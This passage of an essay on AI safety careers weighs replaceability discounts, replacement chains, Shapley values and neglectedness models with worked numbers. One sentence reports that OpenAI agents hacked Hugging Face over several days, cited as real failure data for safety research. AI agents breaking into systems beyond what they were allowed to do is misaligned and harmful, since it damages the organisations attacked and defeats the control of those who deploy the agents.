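In 2015 Benjamin Todd partly retracted the discount on behalf of 80,000 Hours, which had made it one of its key ideas. He still thought that people add less in a job than they appear to, because someone else might have done the work, but he objected that readers had taken "less" to mean "almost nothing". Some reasoned that they would have little impact at an excellent nonprofit because another applicant would otherwise take the job, and others excused harmful jobs in the same way. The replaceability argument doesn't show how large the discount is. If a job appears to do an enormous amount of good and the true figure is half that, the job is still very valuable.

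### Why the discount may be small

Todd gave three reasons not to assume that the discount is large. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. The person offered the job is the top candidate and may be much better than the runner-up. And the runner-up is free to do useful work elsewhere.

Each reason affects one term in the formula *a* − *p*(*r* − *b*) from the previous section. Multiplied out, it becomes:

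your contribution = *a* − *pr* + *pb*

Let *p* be the chance that the employer would have filled the post without you. Your impact from taking the post is your own output, minus *p* times the runner-up's output there, plus *p* times the value of what the runner-up does instead. The last term includes *p* because if the post would have stayed empty without you, the runner-up does the same thing either way.

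Suppose you would produce 10 units of good a year in a post. Without you, the employer has an 80% chance of hiring the runner-up, who would produce 9 units there or 4 elsewhere. If you take the post, your 10 units replace an expected 7.2 (80% of 9) from the runner-up, whose work elsewhere adds back an expected 3.2 (80% of 4). You therefore add 6 units. Simply subtracting the runner-up's output in the post from yours would give 1.

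In practice, you rarely know the inputs this well. If *p* could be anything from 50% to 100%, *r* anything from 6 to 9 and *b* anything from 0 to 6, your contribution could be anything from 1 unit to 10. If you are much better than the runner-up, she also tends to have a less valuable alternative, since someone who would do the job badly may not do much good elsewhere either. If she would do exactly as much good elsewhere as in the post, *r* and *b* cancel and you add your full 10, however good she is.

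A defender of the discount can accept Todd's reasons and reply that they make the discount uncertain without showing that it is small. For some jobs, the inputs to the estimate are fairly clear. AI safety employers report long vacancies for certain posts, but an organisation with 20 candidates it would happily hire will hire another if one turns the job down. Todd also kept using replaceability as an argument for earning to give, as MacAskill had, though he now called it relatively weak and put more weight on the flexibility of donations and on some people being unusually good at earning money.

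He recommended that everyone else either investigate the particular job, for example by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, or rely on considerations that matter whatever the discount is. These include how well the job suits them and how valuable the organisation's work is.

### Replacement chains

The value of what the runner-up does instead is especially hard to estimate, because she may take a job that someone else would otherwise have had. In his 2012 thesis, Todd called a comparison with your immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis". He objected that it leaves out the "Iteration Effect", in which one replacement leads to another. His "Sophisticated Analysis" covers every step in the chain.

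*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* (Kirsten, 2021) describes such a chain among software developers. You take a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. That person goes to Charity C and displaces someone who probably wasn't fully qualified. The table adds invented outputs for the four people.

| Charity | If you take the job | If you don't | Difference |
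|---|---|---|---|
| A | You: 10 | Runner-up: 9 | 1 |
| B | Runner-up: 9 | Third developer: 8 | 1 |
| C | Third developer: 8 | Fourth developer: 7 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 24 | 3 |

The 9 and the 8 appear in both columns and cancel, which leaves 10 − 7 = 3. Your contribution is your output minus that of the last person displaced, plus whatever that person does next. If the fourth developer leaves for other work worth 2 units, you add 5. If she takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty and produces 7 there, you add 10, even though your job had plenty of applicants. Kirsten thinks this can happen with scarce skills such as machine learning, where one more expert frees a rival applicant to fill a vacancy.

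The subtraction is this simple only if the jobs are equally important and each person does equally well in all of them. If work at A matters three times as much as work at C, and work at B twice as much, the totals become 56 and 50, so you add 6. Each gap in the chain is now weighted by the importance of the job.

Erich Grunewald used simulations in 2022 to see how far people would go wrong by looking only at the first gap. He created two fields and drew each person's talent and each job's multiplier from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The most talented people got the jobs with the highest multipliers, and each person's output was their talent times their job's multiplier. Grunewald then picked a random jobholder from each field, treated the two as one person choosing between the fields, and recorded which field she would choose under four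 methods. He repeated this 10,000 times for each scenario. The last four columns show how often each method favoured Field A.

| Field A | Field B | Own output | Own output minus runner-up's | Own output minus that of the last person to get a job | Full effect on both fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 50% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 more talented people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 70% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
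| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 100 people, 10 jobs | 51% | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 200 people, 100 jobs | 68% | 56% | 56% | 57% |

When two fields differ only in size, and one is ten times as large as the other, the larger field is the right choice 49% of the time. Someone who compared herself only with the runner-up would choose it 26% of the time. She looks harder to replace in the small field because the next person down tends to be further behind there. But this lead matters much less than it seems to, because the runner-up takes the next job down and does it better than whoever would otherwise have had it.

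People could make the same mistake about one field as it grows. If AI safety had ten times as many applicants and ten times as many jobs, a typical new hire would be much closer to the runner-up. She might conclude that her contribution had collapsed, even if she was as far ahead of the last person to get a job as she would have been before. (Diminishing returns might still reduce her contribution, but that is a separate effect.)

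The percentages are a rough test, since two methods can favour Field A equally often and still disagree about individual cases. But they show that comparing yourself with the runner-up gave the wrong answer in at least 23% of the runs with one large and one small field. Grunewald gave only a 15% probability that people would have noticeably more impact if they compared themselves with the last person to get a job.

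His model also assumes that displaced people always move straight to the next job down, and that people without a job in the field produce nothing. In practice, the chain can break early. In the example with three charities, suppose each displaced developer has a 50% chance of taking the next job and otherwise leaves the field for work of no special value. Your expected contribution falls from 3 units to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 1.75. If the runner-up always leaves, it falls to 1, the same as in the simple comparison.

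Some evidence suggests that chains break in effective altruism more generally. A commenter on *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* (2020) cited a survey in which 353 people said they had applied for a job at an effective altruist organisation and 207 said they worked at one. The two groups presumably overlap, so fewer than 353 were still looking. But the article itself quotes an account of people near the top of their courses at highly competitive universities who had applied for at least five such jobs and got none.

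In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, an interview from the same year, Todd said that the movement had no equivalent of Teach For America, which can train and employ thousands of graduates. He added that government and universities had useful work for many more people. A runner-up who goes there is still part of a chain, but one that is much harder to trace.

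### How employers and other workers respond

The chain in the example has a fixed number of jobs, but in many labour markets employers create more jobs when more people are willing to do them. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses supply and demand to examine how many more jobs employers create when one more person is willing to work.

The answer depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *e*<sub>d</sub>, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *e*<sub>s</sub>, is the percentage of workers who leave when wages fall by 1%. A newcomer pushes wages down slightly until there is room for one more person, and the room comes partly from new jobs and partly from other workers leaving. New jobs provide this share of it:

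increase in employment = *e*<sub>d</sub> ÷ (*e*<sub>d</sub> + *e*<sub>s</sub>)

In a field of 1,000 workers with a demand elasticity of 1.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, one newcomer lowers wages by 0.05%. Employers respond by hiring more, which raises employment by 1.5 × 0.05% × 1,000 = 0.75 jobs, and 0.5 × 0.05% × 1,000 = 0.25 workers leave.

If 1,000 newcomers would lead to 750 extra jobs, each of them adds 0.75 jobs on average. Most newcomers who lower wages by a twentieth of a percent have no noticeable effect, but an occasional one leads an employer to create a job.

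If the two elasticities are equal, the increase is 0.5. 80,000 Hours expects less than that in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to other industries, and between 0.5 and 1 in the charity sector, where many workers care about the work itself and are slower to leave. It expects almost no increase where regulators or professional bodies limit the number of places, and an increase close to 1 in very specialised jobs that employers struggle to fill. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same fraction, and Todd suggested a range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a comment on it. Any of these figures above zero is too high to justify ignoring your direct work.

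They are educated guesses, however. Economists have measured few of these elasticities for particular occupations, and the measurements can vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites one study that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. Over that range, with a demand elasticity of 1, the formula gives anything from 0.2 to 0.9 jobs. The model also assumes that workers are equally skilled, so it leaves out any difference between you and the runner-up.

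Kuhn argues that some employers don't have a fixed number of posts. He says the trading firm Jane Street, for example, hires everyone it finds who is good enough. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so employment rises by a full job. Paul Christiano, who had written about replaceability in 2013, replied in the comments that the standard for "good enough" can move. As more able people enter finance, each additional one is worth less to the industry, so firms gradually become choosier and eventually turn away someone they would once have hired. The increase in employment is then closer to what supply and demand would predict.

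They also disagreed about what to do when hiring is too opaque to model. Kuhn thought the opacity made the discount highly suspect. Christiano thought it didn't justify assuming that taking a job adds one whole worker, and would have used the simple economic estimate unless there was clear evidence against it.

In his 2013 post, Christiano had followed displacement much further. Each displaced worker displaces another, so the effect of taking a particular job spreads across the economy. He suggested that someone who chooses work partly for its social value slightly changes what the workforce as a whole is willing to work for, and therefore which jobs get done. On this view, the job you take matters less than how much weight you give to doing good when you choose it. Christiano said he didn't know whether the analysis was reasonable and hoped someone who knew more economics would examine it.

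### Colleagues who share the same aims

The arguments so far treat other people's behaviour as something to predict, but colleagues with the same aims can also decide together who should do what. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on replaceability lists a 2021 post by Owen Cotton-Barratt, *Forget replaceability? (for ~community projects)*. As the title suggests, the case for dropping the concept is strongest where people already work as a group.

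*Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of Allison, who works on factory farming, and Bettina, who works on AI safety, though each would do much better in the other's job. If they swap, both causes get a better worker, so the swap is an improvement whichever cause is more important. One objection is that people may not work hard enough to excel at a job they don't consider the best use of their time.

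Calculating counterfactual impact separately for each person in a joint project can also count the same good more than once. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines that Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, and that a project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. If they fund it together, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because neither could have funded it alone. Their impacts add up to 30, twice what the project achieved.

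Individual counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

Sempere proposes using the Shapley value instead, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it. It is the average of what a person adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. For project P there are two orders:

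| Order | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 0 | 15 |
| Bob, then Alice | 15 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The two Shapley values add up to 15, the total, as Shapley values always do. Suppose Alice and Bob could instead fund separate projects, Q and R, which each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. Together they would then produce 20 units instead of 15. Sempere argues that Alice and Bob would choose P if each tried to maximise counterfactual impact (15 rather than 10), but Q and R if each tried to maximise their Shapley value (10 rather than 7.5).

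This overstates the fault in counterfactual reasoning. If Alice expects Bob to fund R, her $1,000 would achieve nothing at P, so she funds Q and they reach 20. They get stuck at 15 only if each expects the other to fund P, and they could avoid that by talking to each other.

Shapley values can also mislead if people apply them carelessly. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards P and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. She should complete P, even though an equal division would credit her with only 7.5. A careful user would reach the same answer by treating Bob's payment as settled, but that makes the calculation an ordinary counterfactual one. Joint reasoning is useful while other people are still deciding and might respond to what Alice does.

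The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that when people each do the most good they can individually, they can produce a worse result together. Clark and Pummer reply in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* that his argument is more controversial than it first appears.

Switching to Shapley values also adds little to the credit given to an applicant with many able rivals. Sempere considers a job in which the successful applicant and the organisation together produce 100 units. All the applicants are equally qualified and would otherwise be idle.

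| Applicants | Each applicant's counterfactual impact | Each applicant's Shapley value | Organisation's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.3 | 75 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.8 | 87.5 |

(Sempere gives 2.38 and 85.71 for seven applicants, but those are the values for six.) As the number of applicants grows, more of the credit goes to whoever created the job. This is still a discount for replaceability, but a more gradual one.

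The better lesson for job-seekers is to look for the best overall allocation of people to jobs. Suppose you would produce 10 units in a research job or 8 in an operations job, and a colleague would produce 9 in research or 2 in operations. You are the better researcher, but together you produce 17 units if you take the operations job and only 12 if you take the research job. Counterfactual reasoning gives the same answer if you include what your colleague would do, which is easy when the two of you know each other. But AI safety organisations mostly hire separately, and an applicant seldom knows who else has applied or what those people would do if turned down.

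### The effect on applicants

Worries about replaceability can also stop good candidates from applying. Todd was concerned that 80,000 Hours had discouraged some people too much from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He apologised for this and for taking too long to correct the message.

Dawn Drescher wrote in a May 2026 entry in *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes* that over 12 years she almost always avoided applying for jobs in effective altruism, though they often seemed like dream jobs. She feared displacing a better candidate and so doing serious harm. That candidate might then drift away from altruistic work, or at worst help make AI more powerful, whereas Drescher knew that she could keep earning to give for years. She was not afraid of rejection, and for the jobs with the most responsibility it would have been a relief. To avoid displacing anyone, she looked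 for organisations that could hire everyone above a certain standard, or waited for an invitation to apply.

You could take the job from a better candidate, as she feared, but only if the employer misjudges the two of you. Suppose you are equally likely to be 2 units better or 2 units worse than the strongest rival, and the employer picks the better candidate 70% of the time. On average, applying gains 0.7 units from the cases where the employer rightly picks you and loses 0.3 from the cases where it wrongly picks you, a net gain of 0.4. Even if the employer chose at random, the gains and losses would cancel out.

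Drescher later changed her mind for similar reasons. She accepted that employers knew things about the candidates that she didn't. Hiring managers had told her that some applicants lie about their qualifications, so if she didn't apply, the job might go to someone much worse. She also came to doubt that a rival was likely to be both a better candidate and quicker to give up on doing good. And although one world-renowned researcher could not fill every job, she had been comparing herself to that researcher's polished work.

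One reader replied that much of this was familiar, especially from before 2022. Two people's experiences can't show how common the problem is, and Drescher had other reasons for holding back, including a fear of humiliation if she got a job and did it badly.

Encouraging everyone to apply also has drawbacks. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* sets out two opposing views. One is that anyone who might be the best candidate should apply, because performance varies so much and people judge their own ability so badly. The other is that most jobs that don't need rare skills will attract someone better suited, and that people who plan a career around getting such a job may waste important early years and feel misled by the effective altruism movement. The article quotes a job-seeker whom more than one person had seriously encouraged to apply to be chief operating officer of Open Philanthropy.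 The job went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's election campaign. A commenter recommended applying to effective altruist organisations and useful employers outside the movement at the same time, and asking the hiring manager how much difference you would make.

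## The case for moving to neglected work, and how fast returns fall

One way to avoid displacing another applicant is to do work that nobody else is doing. Many people in effective altruism think that anyone who wants to do good should leave crowded work, because others have already taken the best opportunities there. *Against neglectedness* criticizes this view, using climate change as an example. 80,000 Hours listed the American government's spending of about $8 billion a year on climate change as an argument against working on it, and the essay's author kept meeting people who dismissed the problem only because it was "not very neglected".

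The same reasoning applies within AI safety. Suppose 500 people work on one kind of research and 20 on another that matters just as much. If returns fall steeply as people join, a researcher in the larger group would do more good in the smaller one. If returns fall slowly, she should probably work on whichever kind she does best.

### The logarithmic model

People who make this argument usually assume that progress grows with the logarithm of the resources devoted to a problem:

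progress = *k* × ln *R*

Here *R* is the amount of resources, such as the number of workers, and *k* combines the problem's importance and tractability. Every doubling of *R* adds the same amount of progress, about 0.69*k*, whether the field grows from 100 people to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The slope of ln *R* is 1/*R*, so

value of one more worker ≈ *k* ÷ *R*

This is the ITN formula again, with 1/*R* as neglectedness. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the formula holds by definition, whatever the shape of the curve. It becomes a prediction only if tractability stays constant as the field grows. *Concave and convex altruism* derives *k*/*R* from the logarithm and warns that the algebra can make the assumption of constant tractability seem necessarily true.

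Between the 2022 and 2025 head counts, the technical workforce doubled and the non-technical workforce grew fivefold. If *k* did not change, an extra technical worker added half as much in 2025 as in 2022, and an extra non-technical worker added a fifth as much. If *k* is also the same for both kinds of work, an extra non-technical worker added as much as three extra technical workers in 2022 but only 1.2 in 2025, so neglectedness alone is now a weak reason to move from research into policy.

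The fall to a fifth is probably too steep, because the 2022 count left out people at policy organisations that already existed. If there were 200 non-technical workers that year instead of 100, the fall would be to two fifths. An undercount by the same proportion in both years would not change the result, which depends only on the ratio between the two counts.

### What could have raised *k*

To cancel the effect of this growth, *k* would have had to double for technical work and rise fivefold for the rest. It may well have risen, for several reasons.

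The stakes may be higher. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, begins with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But someone who was already confident in 2022 that such systems were coming should raise their estimate of the stakes less than someone who doubted it.

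Researchers also have better material to study. A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* described AI safety as stuck on the flat early part of its returns curve, because nobody was building anything like a dangerous AI and research papers could only inform more research papers. That is no longer true. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, helped investigate it. Safety methods are more likely to be useful if researchers can try them on real failures than if they can only reason about them.

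In policy, *k* depends on whether anyone in power is ready to act. An adviser can achieve more while officials are drafting rules than when they have no plans to draft any. The government AI institutes founded since 2022 give policy specialists people to advise, though a change of government could reverse this.

A nearer deadline can greatly change the value of an extra person-year of work. If advanced AI is 20 years away, a field of 1,100 people will put in 22,000 person-years before it arrives, and one more person-year adds 0.0045% to the total. If it is four years away, they will put in 4,400, and one more adds 0.023%, five times as much. These figures leave out past work and future growth in the field. Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as one reason for expanding quickly. However, for research that needs ten years to produce anything usable, a four-year deadline lowers *k*, perhaps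 to almost nothing.

These are reasons to expect a rise, but nobody has measured *k*, so we don't know how large the rise will be. *R* may also become harder to measure. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to fully automate AI research and development within a year or two. If AI systems then do most safety research as well, *R* will jump even if the number of people stays the same.

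### Where the logarithm comes from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave the ITN framework its quantitative form, has two theoretical arguments for logarithmic returns. The first concerns a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that work achieves nothing until the total reaches some threshold, at which point the problem is solved. The threshold could be anywhere between *x* and *y*, and he treats each doubling within that range as equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time people have put in *z* is then

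chance of success = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 person-years to solve, with a one-in-three chance that it takes less than 1,000, and each doubling of total work adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. Before anyone starts, the 1,001st person-year has an estimated 0.014% chance of solving the problem. If the first 1,000 person-years fail, the easiest third of the possibilities is ruled out, and the chance for the next person-year rises to 0.022%. After 10,000 person-years without success, it is 0.004%. Ten times as much past work therefore makes the next person-year five times less likely to solve the problem, rather than ten times.

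The second argument is about a field with many separate problems. Suppose ten problems take one person-year each, ten take ten and ten take 100, and all are equally valuable. The three batches then take 10, 100 and 1,000 person-years to solve. Each batch does as much good as the one before but takes ten times the work, which is the logarithmic pattern. According to Cotton-Barratt, this pattern appears whenever the difficulties of problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and have little connection with their benefits.

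Real researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so he also modelled people who split their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspected the slower decline was an artefact of the model's fixed list of problems, which people gradually use up, since more work in real fields usually turns up more questions.

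He warned that the pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the next. In his models, resources are all the work ever done on a problem, but people apply the models using a head count of those working on it now. The two measures give the same ratios if a field has always grown at a steady rate. But a field that has had 600 workers for 30 years has used up many more of its easy problems than one that reached 600 last year. The ITN formula still scores them as equally neglected.

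### Fields that are too small

*k*/*R* is too optimistic for a nearly empty field, because it gives an enormous value to the first worker, who may in practice achieve very little. *A cause can be too neglected* describes an investigation into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these problems, which at first looked like an advantage. But it also meant that whoever started would have to build up the basic knowledge, hire beginners whom nobody could train, and raise money from people who had never heard of the problem.

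Returns can rise before they fall. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that very small organisations often do much better as they grow, so it isn't obvious that a charity's fifth employee adds less than its fourth.

Suppose a new area needs 10 person-years of groundwork before it produces anything, after which progress is *k* × ln(*R*/10), where *R* is the total person-years spent. An established area with the same *k* already has 100 person-years of work behind it and needs no more groundwork. Five people working for a year would produce nothing in the new area but would add 0.05*k* in the established one. Twenty people who move together would add 0.69*k* in the new area, nearly four times the 0.18*k* they would add in the established one. So whether one person should move may depend on whether others will too. *Concave and convex altruism* describes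 ten people who would each be happy to support any of ten such projects, provided they all pick the same one.

A firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and keep growing until returns start to diminish. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that a research institute may be unable to convince donors that it would also become more efficient with growth, so increasing returns could last longer in charitable work. AI safety as a whole is well past the stage of increasing returns, but a speciality with three researchers may not be. Its set-up costs are probably lower than those of baitfish welfare because it can draw on trained people and sympathetic donors from the rest of the field.

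Some problems are also all-or-nothing. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and a bill two votes short of a majority doesn't become law. *Against neglectedness* argues that if the amount of work needed is fixed, every part of it is equally valuable and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. Cotton-Barratt's first argument answers this well when nobody knows how much work is needed, as in most research, because the uncertainty makes expected returns diminish even though the actual returns come all at once. It is less convincing for a bill whose supporters can count votes, since each vote they win brings the next one closer to being decisive. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* also criticises effective altruists for assuming diminishing returns when they assess attempts to change institutions.

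### Money and people as separate resources

The formula *k*/*R* treats resources as one quantity, but research needs both money and people. Someone from 80,000 Hours, replying to *Against neglectedness*, suggested measuring effective resources by multiplying the square root of funding by the square root of talent. If funding quadruples and talent stays the same, effective resources double.

How an extra worker's value changes depends on the returns curve. She becomes twice as valuable if progress is proportional to effective resources, but her value stays the same if progress grows with the logarithm of those resources. Neither case supports treating the rise in AI safety funding as a reason for workers to stay away, although it would count as crowding under 80,000 Hours' own scoring rubric.

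### Neglected for a good reason

An area may have few workers because others looked at it and decided it wasn't worth their time, as with research into ageing. Suppose 100 people work in area A and 10 in area B, and you think *k* is 100 in both. One more worker would add 1 unit in A and 10 in B. But if the people in A went there because they knew its *k* was really 1,000, one more worker would add 10 units in either area.

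*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers the extreme case, in which all other funders share your values and know as much as you do. They move money to wherever the next dollar does the most good until every funded area is equally worthwhile at the margin. An area's small budget is then no evidence of how much good more money would do there, and the areas with no funding are the least worthwhile to fund. The article therefore recommends problems that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do, such as having different values, which is similar to 80,000 Hours' advice. *Neglectedness is not enough* adds that the reason for the neglect should guide what kind of work to do.

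The objection that work may be neglected for good reason has more force within AI safety than it had against the field as a whole. In 2016, most of the world's funders had never seriously considered AI risk, so their failure to fund the work was only weak evidence that it was useless. When an area within the field is neglected today, people who share its aims have passed it over, and they may know why it is unpromising.

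People may also have passed over an area because they lacked the time to look at it. Jake Mendel, a member of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, writes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that when it isn't funding something, the reason is often that nobody there has the capacity or expertise to judge it. A critic replied that few of the foundation's grantmakers understand the ideas of researchers who focus on the hardest parts of making AI do what people intend, so it rarely funds those researchers. An area neglected for these reasons would be worth taking seriously, because they have nothing to do with its value. A researcher thinking of moving could ask grantmakers and people who have left the area why it is neglected.

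### Evidence from other research fields

Evidence from other fields on how fast returns to research fall depends heavily on how people measure output. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found that the number of papers in a field grew in proportion to the number of authors raised to the power of 1.03 in physics, 1.07 in mathematics and 1.01 in economics. Doubling the authors therefore slightly more than doubled the papers, so returns don't diminish by this measure.

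*Below the Surface* (2026) reports that output per researcher is roughly flat but breakthroughs per researcher are falling. It cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that doubling the power of computer processors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each doubling counts as one unit of progress, this increase is about what logarithmic returns would produce. Some of it may be specific to chips, though, because they are approaching physical limits and becoming much more expensive to make.

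A doubling may also be the wrong unit. A commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* calculated that each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in the early 1970s. For AI safety, the relevant unit is the reduction in risk, which may not resemble either doublings or the number of transistors added.

*Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros, 2012) argues that results grew far more slowly than the resources spent on them in two areas: life expectancy over 170 years and weather forecasting over 50. Life expectancy also depends on wealth and sanitation, so it is a loose measure of what research achieves. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) found that, in every field studied, doubling a researcher's funding less than doubled both their articles and their highly cited articles. That is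 a reason to spread grants among more people, but it doesn't show how returns change as a whole field grows.

The choice of curve greatly affects the estimates for AI safety. The table shows the value of one more worker in 2025 as a percentage of the value in 2022, if *k* is unchanged.

| How progress grows with the number of workers | Technical worker | Non-technical worker |
|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm | 50% | 20% |
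| With the square root | 71% | 45% |
| In proportion | 100% | 100% |
| With the power of 1.03, like physics papers | 102% | 105% |

The last two rows are hard to believe for work meant to solve a problem, since ten papers can easily repeat each other. The choice between the first two is much less clear.

### Coefficient Giving's growth as a test

The most direct evidence from AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Mendel reports that its technical safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for over $140 million in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the team tripled in size, and its staff thought that the distribution of impact per dollar "stayed about the same", for the best grants as well as the marginal ones.

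If returns were logarithmic and these grants were the field's only resources, the last dollar in 2025 would have done about 29% as much good as the last dollar in 2024. The field's total resources, *R*, also include other funders' money, so the expected fall is smaller if that money grew more slowly. Spending on the foundation's wider portfolio, which includes security work and efforts to bring people into the field, rose from $168 million to $351 million, so the same calculation gives 48%.

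Returns may have appeared not to fall because the foundation hadn't already taken the best opportunities at $40 million. Diminishing returns depend on funders taking the best opportunities first, and a small team can't fund those it hasn't found. Grantmakers also help to create projects. One researcher asked Mendel for $10,000 to run an experiment, and after several conversations the foundation gave him and a colleague $1 million to attempt something more ambitious. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. But the money and the number of grantmakers grew together, so the results show little about what would have happened if only the money had grown. A rise in *k* during the year may also have hidden some of the decline.

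The staff's judgement is weak evidence. The team was assessing its own grants in a post that advertised jobs on the team, and it published no scores that outsiders could check. Much of the research had not yet had time to succeed or fail. A fixed standard could also produce the same impression, because if grantmakers reject everything below a certain level, the worst grant they accept will look about equally good each year, even as proposals above that level become harder to find.

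Such a standard seems to matter. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organisations could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet the foundation's current standard. This is an example of diminishing returns within an organisation. A better test would be to have outside experts rate a random sample of grants from both years without knowing which year each came from.

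### The view that the whole field is still too small

Some people think that crowding hardly matters yet because AI safety is still tiny compared with the problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that very little of the infrastructure the world needs for advanced AI exists, and that dozens of projects still need someone to start them. Its examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking whether parties to an agreement are keeping it. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them. On this view, newcomers should join wherever they would do the best work and shouldn't avoid an area because it is popular.

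Logarithmic returns are compatible with much of this. Suppose a policy specialist would have done 50 times as much good in AI safety in 2022 as in her next-best career. If that advantage has since fallen by four-fifths, she would still do ten times as much good in AI safety, and should still join. After the same decline, someone who started with only a threefold advantage would do more good elsewhere. The projects that need founders are also a stronger reason to join for people who can found organisations than for newcomers in general. The commenter who named the five organisations had stopped urging friends who seemed suitable to apply for jobs in response to such appeals, because employers often turned out to want much more experience than they had advertised.

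Whether a researcher should move to a smaller area within the field depends partly on how fast returns fall as an area grows. If one area has 500 people and an equally important one has 20, logarithmic returns make the next worker in the smaller area 25 times as valuable. A researcher should then choose the smaller area even if she would be only a tenth as productive there. If progress instead grows with the square root of the number of workers, the next worker in the smaller area is only five times as valuable, and the same researcher should choose the larger one. A tenfold difference in productivity is possible, since 80,000 Hours' framework allows for personal fit to make up to a hundredfold difference between problems.

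## How much better the person hired is than the runner-up

A tenfold difference in productivity also makes the better of two applicants for the same post hard to replace. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (MacKinlay, 2025) models this competition from the point of view of someone considering a career change. MacKinlay is a research scientist at Australia's national science agency.

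### Alice's gamble

Alice is a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates $18,000 a year, about 10% of her income. She has saved enough to take six months off and apply for jobs at AI safety organisations. Such a job would pay $60,000 less and she would stop donating, so it would cost her $78,000 a year. MacKinlay measures the good she would do in the job by the size of the donation that would achieve as much. Suppose the job does $100,000 worth of good a year, and Alice values a dollar of good as much as a dollar of pay. The job then leaves her $22,000 a year better off by her own standards.

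Let *g* be this yearly gain, *c* the yearly cost of searching, *j* the number of openings she can apply for each year and *q* her chance of success with each. She discounts later years at a rate *d* because she may change jobs again or advanced AI may arrive, so a gain of *g* a year is worth *g* ÷ *d* in total.

expected value of trying = (*j* × *q* × *g* ÷ *d* − *c*) × *T*

*T* is the expected length of the search, also discounted. It is always positive, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the part in brackets is positive too. Setting that part to zero gives the break-even success rate:

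*q* = (*c* × *d*) ÷ (*j* × *g*)

The search costs Alice $25,000 over six months. Suppose that 24 suitable openings appear each year, so she makes 12 applications in that time at $2,083 each. Suppose also that her discount rate is one third, which makes a yearly gain worth three times its annual amount. The job is then worth 3 × $22,000, or $66,000, and she breaks even if each application has a 3.2% chance of success. Over 12 applications, this gives her a 32% chance of getting a job, so trying can be rational even though she will probably fail.

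How long her savings last doesn't affect whether the gamble is worth taking, because it isn't in the break-even formula. A longer search only makes the expected gain or loss larger.

The result is very sensitive to how much good the job does. If the job does $80,000 of good a year instead of $100,000, Alice's gain falls to $2,000 and her break-even rate rises to 35%. MacKinlay acknowledged in a comment that converting impact into dollars "smuggles in multiple subjective factors".

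The formula also treats applications as independent, although someone who suits one employer tends to suit others. Suppose Alice is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 6.4% chance each time, or a weak one with no chance. Her average chance per application is still 3.2%, but her chance of getting a job in 12 attempts drops from 32% to 27%. After six rejections, she should estimate her chance on the next application at only 2.6%, which is below break-even.

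### The best number of applicants for the field

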